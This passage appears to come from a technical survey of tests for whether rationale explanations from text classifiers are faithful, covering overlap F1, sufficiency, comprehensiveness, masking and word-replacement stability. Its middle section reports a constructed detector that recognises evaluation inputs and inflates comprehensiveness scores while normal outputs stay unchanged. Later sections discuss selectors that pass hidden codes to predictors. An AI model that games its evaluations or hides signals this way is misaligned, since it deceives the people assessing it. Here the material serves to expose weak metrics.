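The most common test compares the selected words with words that annotators marked as evidence. Suppose annotators mark ten words in a review and the model selects eight, including six of the ten. Precision is the share of selected words that annotators marked, here 6/8 = 0.75. Recall is the share of marked words that the model selected, here 6/10 = 0.60. The F1 score combines them:

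$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=\frac{2\times0.75\times0.60}{1.35}\approx0.67$$

F1 is low if either part is low, so a model can't score well by selecting a single safe word or the whole review.

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) gathered seven datasets with human rationales into a benchmark and added a stricter score for whole passages. A selected passage counts as a match only if the words it shares with a marked passage make up more than half of all the words in the two combined. On film reviews, the 2016 model of Lei and colleagues had an F1 of 0.322 for words but 0.012 for passages, probably because it selected scattered words. Individual annotators also differed from the majority, matching it with an F1 of 0.80 on film reviews but only 0.62 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles.

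Overlap with human annotations measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, because its calculation doesn't involve the model's prediction. On FEVER, a fact-checking task, DeYoung and colleagues also trained the 2016 model's selector to imitate the annotators. Its word-level F1 rose from 0 to 0.234, while its classification score stayed at 0.72. This training teaches a selector what people expect to see, regardless of what the prediction depends on. A model that relied on a country's name and showed that name as its selection would be faithful, but its overlap score would be zero if the annotators hadn't marked the name.

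Akter et al. (2026) make the same point about images in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*. An explanation can become a better match for the marked lesion in a medical scan without the classifier relying on the lesion any more than before.

### Removing the rationale, or everything else

DeYoung and colleagues also defined two measures that do use the prediction. Let m(x) be the model's confidence in its predicted class on the full text, m(r) its confidence in that class on the rationale alone, and m(x∖r) its confidence on the remaining text. Then

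$$\text{sufficiency}=m(x)-m(r),\qquad \text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)-m(x\setminus r)$$

Suppose the model's confidence is 0.90 on the full text, 0.85 on the rationale alone and 0.30 on the rest. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, and comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. Despite its name, a sufficiency score is good when it is low, because the model is then almost as confident with the rationale alone as with the full text. A high comprehensiveness score is good because the model loses confidence without the rationale.

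The two measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this with a model that has four input features. Rescaled so that confidence on the full input is 1, two of their explanations come out like this:

| Rationale | Confidence on it alone | Confidence on the rest | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
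|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features 2 and 3 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Features 3 and 4 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

The first rationale scores better on sufficiency and the second on comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the general idea of faithfulness doesn't determine which measure to use, so whoever picks one has to justify it by the explanation's purpose. Their case study is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse someone credit.

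Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, applied both measures to rationales that people marked and found several ways the scores can mislead. In one abusive comment with two insults, the annotator marked only one. Removing the marked insult barely changed the classifier's confidence, so comprehensiveness was 0.001, even though that insult alone was enough for the prediction.

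A second problem arises when the classifier favours one class by default. Annotators had marked nothing in a harmless comment, and this empty rationale looked almost perfectly sufficient because the classifier predicts "no attack" even for an empty text. Carton and colleagues therefore compare each score with the score for an empty input. If the model in the example above had a confidence of 0.80 on an empty text, the sufficiency of 0.05 would be much less impressive, because the rationale would recover only half of the difference between 0.80 and 0.90.

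Padding is a third problem. A rationale containing the entire text has perfect sufficiency and loses nothing in comprehensiveness. To detect padding, Carton and colleagues remove words from the rationale at random and measure how fast sufficiency worsens. A slow decline means that many words are irrelevant or redundant.

The scores also depend on the classifier. On five of six datasets, human rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa, a more accurate variant of BERT, than for logistic regression or random forests. Within a single training run, the scores sometimes kept changing after accuracy had stabilized. A difference in scores between two models is therefore weak evidence that one has better explanations.

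### Inputs unlike the training data

Both measures run a classifier on texts with most or some of their words removed. If the classifier was trained only on complete texts, a fall in confidence from 0.90 to 0.30 may mean that the prediction depended on the removed words, or only that the input is unlike the training texts.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give the example of a BERT model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, the tester replaces it with BERT's mask token, which stands for a hidden word. The model never saw that token while training on this task, so the task's training data did not determine how it responds. Its response, and therefore the measured importance of every word, depends largely on the pretrained weights and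 the random initialization.

For select-then-predict models, the problem partly reverses. The predictor has trained on rationales, so 0.85 is meaningful, but it has never trained on full texts or leftovers, so 0.90 and 0.30 may not be. If testers instead run the selector and predictor together on the full text, the confidence already comes from the rationale alone, so sufficiency is zero by construction. DeYoung and colleagues avoided this problem by treating these models as inherently faithful and reporting only how much their rationales overlap with human ones, which leaves the models' faithfulness untested.

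Hsia and colleagues showed that the scores can change greatly while the explanations stay the same. They put a detector in front of a film review classifier to recognise whether an input was an original review, a rationale, or a review with the rationale removed. Original reviews went to the classifier as usual. For the other two kinds of input, the system output whatever confidence would improve the score. With attention-based explanations, comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89, while the classification score and the explanations for the original reviews stayed the same. With randomly chosen words as the explanation, comprehensiveness rose from 0.01 to 0.65, higher than the 0.38 that LIME, a standard post-hoc method, scored without the detector.

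Although nobody would build such a detector by accident, the result shows that these scores depend on how a model behaves on inputs it never receives in normal use, and that behaviour can be almost anything.

To make the unusual inputs familiar to the model, Hase and colleagues propose adding a copy of each training text with between 50% and 95% of its words removed at random. Over six datasets, this lowered accuracy on normal texts by an average of 0.7 points and raised it on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points. With this training, the comprehensiveness of explanations found by random search fell by as much as 24 points on a scale of 100, and their sufficiency on SNLI worsened by 17. Much of the apparent quality of those explanations had come from the models' erratic responses to incomplete text.

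*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) supports this remedy with a statistical test of whether masked texts are out-of-distribution for a model. Masked texts were consistently in-distribution only if the model had been trained on masked texts for its task. However, this training produces a new model, so the scores don't describe a model already in use. EVAL-X also trains on random masks, but it is a separate network, and Hase and colleagues object that its scores may not reflect what the tested model relies on.

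How testers remove words also affects the result. When Hase and colleagues removed random words from film-review sentences, replacing them with zero vectors lowered an ordinary BERT model's accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than replacing them with mask tokens. Removal tests on circuits have the same problem, since setting a node to zero can give a different result from setting it to its average.

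Another option is to train a new classifier on the rationales alone, as FRESH does. Carton and colleagues did this with human rationales, and on four of six datasets the new classifier was more accurate than one trained on full texts and given only the rationales at test time. Some of the errors that seemed to come from missing evidence were therefore due to the full-text classifier's unfamiliarity with rationales as input. But a new classifier can also learn any code in the selections, so high accuracy doesn't rule out encoding.

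### Does sufficiency predict anything useful?

A rationale with a good sufficiency score should contain useful information about the label. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) tested whether models can learn more from such rationales. They used the transformers BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo, with 110 to 160 million parameters each. The 14 tasks were variants of six datasets covering film sentiment, hate speech, arguments, inference between sentences, phrase types and names. The rationales were human-marked or repurposed annotations.

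Kamp and colleagues trained models in two ways. In the first, a model learned to identify which words belonged to the rationale. In the second, called attention regularisation, a model learned its normal task with an extra penalty when its attention weights didn't match the rationale. The researchers expected rationales with good sufficiency scores to be easier to identify and more helpful as guidance.

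The results confirmed neither expectation. Sufficiency did not correlate with how well the models identified rationale words. For guidance, BERT showed a moderate correlation in the expected direction (−0.49), but with only six data points it was far from significant. The other three models showed weak correlations or none.

Guidance raised the average score over three runs on six to eight of the 14 tasks, depending on the model. BERT's score improved by 14% on recognising arguments about new topics, but by only 1% on familiar topics. Guidance did not help Pythia and GPT-Neo, the two models that process text only from left to right, on either version of that task.

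Kamp and colleagues compared the 10% of texts with the highest sufficiency scores, where the model loses the most confidence when it is given only the rationale, with the 10% with the lowest. Contrary to their expectations, the models were right more often on the high-scoring texts. The difference was 62 percentage points for BERT trained with guidance on new argument topics, 75 for GPT-Neo on its most improved task, 9 for Pythia and 1 for ModernBERT.

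Some of this pattern probably follows from how the score is calculated. Kamp and colleagues measured confidence in the correct label, whereas DeYoung and colleagues had used the predicted label. With two classes, a score of 0.6 is possible only if confidence in the correct label is at least 0.6 on the full text, so the original model must be right. A score of −0.6 is possible only if that confidence is at most 0.4, so the original model must be wrong. Texts that are easy or hard for the original model will often be easy or hard for the guided version too.

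Kamp and colleagues propose calling sufficiency "contextual impact", which seems a better name, because it reflects how much the words outside the rationale change the prediction. A low score can mean that the rationale is strong, but it can also mean that the surrounding text adds nothing or supports a different prediction. Since their rationales came from annotations rather than selectors, we can't conclude from the study whether any select-then-predict model is faithful. But the study does give a reason not to read a sufficiency score as the amount of information in a rationale.

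### Changing one word

Another kind of test changes the text slightly and checks whether the selection changes too. Zheng and colleagues did this with two models trained to sort film sentences into five classes. The model with HardKuma-type gates selected 24.9% of the words and classified 47.3% of the sentences correctly. The other, which used REINFORCE like the 2016 model, selected 23.1% of the words and classified 43.3% of the sentences correctly.

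To change a sentence, Zheng and colleagues hid one noun, verb or adjective and had BERT suggest 30 replacements. They used the suggestion that BERT ranked highest among those the WordNet dictionary listed as synonyms. In "A pleasurably jacked-up piece of action moviemaking", for example, "piece" became "slice". Graduate students checked 100 of these changes and judged that 91 preserved the sentiment. For all 91, they also thought the original rationale still supported the prediction.

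Zheng and colleagues then looked only at changes that left the model's prediction the same:

| | HardKuma-type | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale changed | 33.5% | 22.6% |
| Share of selection changes at the replaced word | 29.6% | 78.3% |
| Share elsewhere in the sentence | 70.4% | 21.7% |

In the HardKuma-type model, selection changes often occurred five or more words from the replacement, and they were spread over many sentences. In most cases, though, only one word entered or left the rationale. The selection of adjectives and adverbs, which carry most of the sentiment, was also relatively stable.

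The difference between the two models is less certain than the instability itself. Zheng and colleagues trained one HardKuma-type model and compared it with one REINFORCE model, but both kinds can vary a lot between training runs. They also counted any word with a nonzero gate as selected, so some changes may involve words that the HardKuma-type model includes only at partial strength. Some replacements were ungrammatical, such as "have" for "has", and it might be reasonable for the selection to change in response. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the more accurate model's greater instability may hint at a trade-off between performance and interpretability, but two models are too few to establish one.

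They also tested whether people could learn to predict the selector's behaviour. Graduate students with machine learning experience saw ten examples of its real choices before and after a word replacement, then had to tell real choices from mismatched ones in 20 new cases. They got 45 of 80 pairs right (56%), and guessing would do at least this well about one time in six. With so few answers, the study can't rule out a modest ability to recognise the real choices, but it gives no sign that ten examples are enough to understand a selector.

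Instability makes it hard to generalise from a rationale. If replacing "piece" with "slice" changes which words the model selects, a reader can't use the rationale for one sentence to predict the rationale for the other. Zheng and colleagues add that such unexplained changes could act as hidden signals to the predictor.

Instability alone doesn't make a rationale unfaithful. If a review calls a film both "funny" and "charming", and either word is enough, a selector can switch between them while the prediction still depends on whichever word it passes on. The exclusion guarantee also holds before and after the switch. A stable selection can also be misleading. The first-word selector that Zheng and colleagues invented would do very well on a stability test, because the positions it selects change only when its hidden prediction does.

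### Which failures each test can catch

Another kind of test uses data in which the relevant evidence is known. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) modify datasets this way to examine rationales, attention and saliency maps, which score each input by its influence on the output. For instance, a tester could assign labels at random and then add a particular word to every text labelled positive. A model that predicts the new labels accurately on unseen texts must use that word, so a rationale that omits it is incomplete. Zheng and colleagues report that the rationale models in this study sometimes selected words known to have no influence on the label, especially when REINFORCE made training difficult.

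The table compares the tests when applied to a select-then-predict model. "Omitted evidence" means that something influenced the selector's choice but does not appear in the rationale.

| Test | Encoding | Degeneration | Omitted evidence | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with human marks | only codes in implausible words | usually | only evidence people marked | only by comparing runs |
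| Sufficiency, with the model's own predictor | no | no | no | no |
| Comprehensiveness, with a new network trained on the leftovers | crude codes | yes | if the leftovers predict the label | no |
| EVAL-X | arbitrary codes, but not plausible words | yes | sometimes | no |
| STRIPE-X | yes, if its estimates are accurate | yes | if the choice of words reveals it | no |
| Known evidence | if the rationale omits it | yes | yes, for the known evidence | no |
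| Word replacement | no | no | no | yes |

Sufficiency fails throughout as a test of faithfulness because the predictor has learned to use whatever the selector gives it, even a hyphen. It is more useful for post-hoc explanations of an ordinary classifier, which hasn't learned to read the selections as a code.

Like complement control, comprehensiveness catches a selector that signals the label with a hyphen, because the remaining text still predicts the label. But if a long review repeats its verdict, a faithful selection gets a bad score for the same reason. The test also misses a selector that, as Zheng and colleagues suggest, passes on all the relevant words along with its signal. The remaining text then no longer predicts the label, and the extra words make the rationale look more reasonable.

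An attacker's success rate, as in A2I, is another check for degeneration, but it misses codes made of words that are real evidence for the label. STRIPE-X comes closest to testing for encoding directly, but its estimates are hard to make for long texts with many possible selections. Tests with known evidence avoid those estimates, but their results apply to a model trained on the modified data. The same design may behave differently on real reviews, where nobody knows which words it should need.
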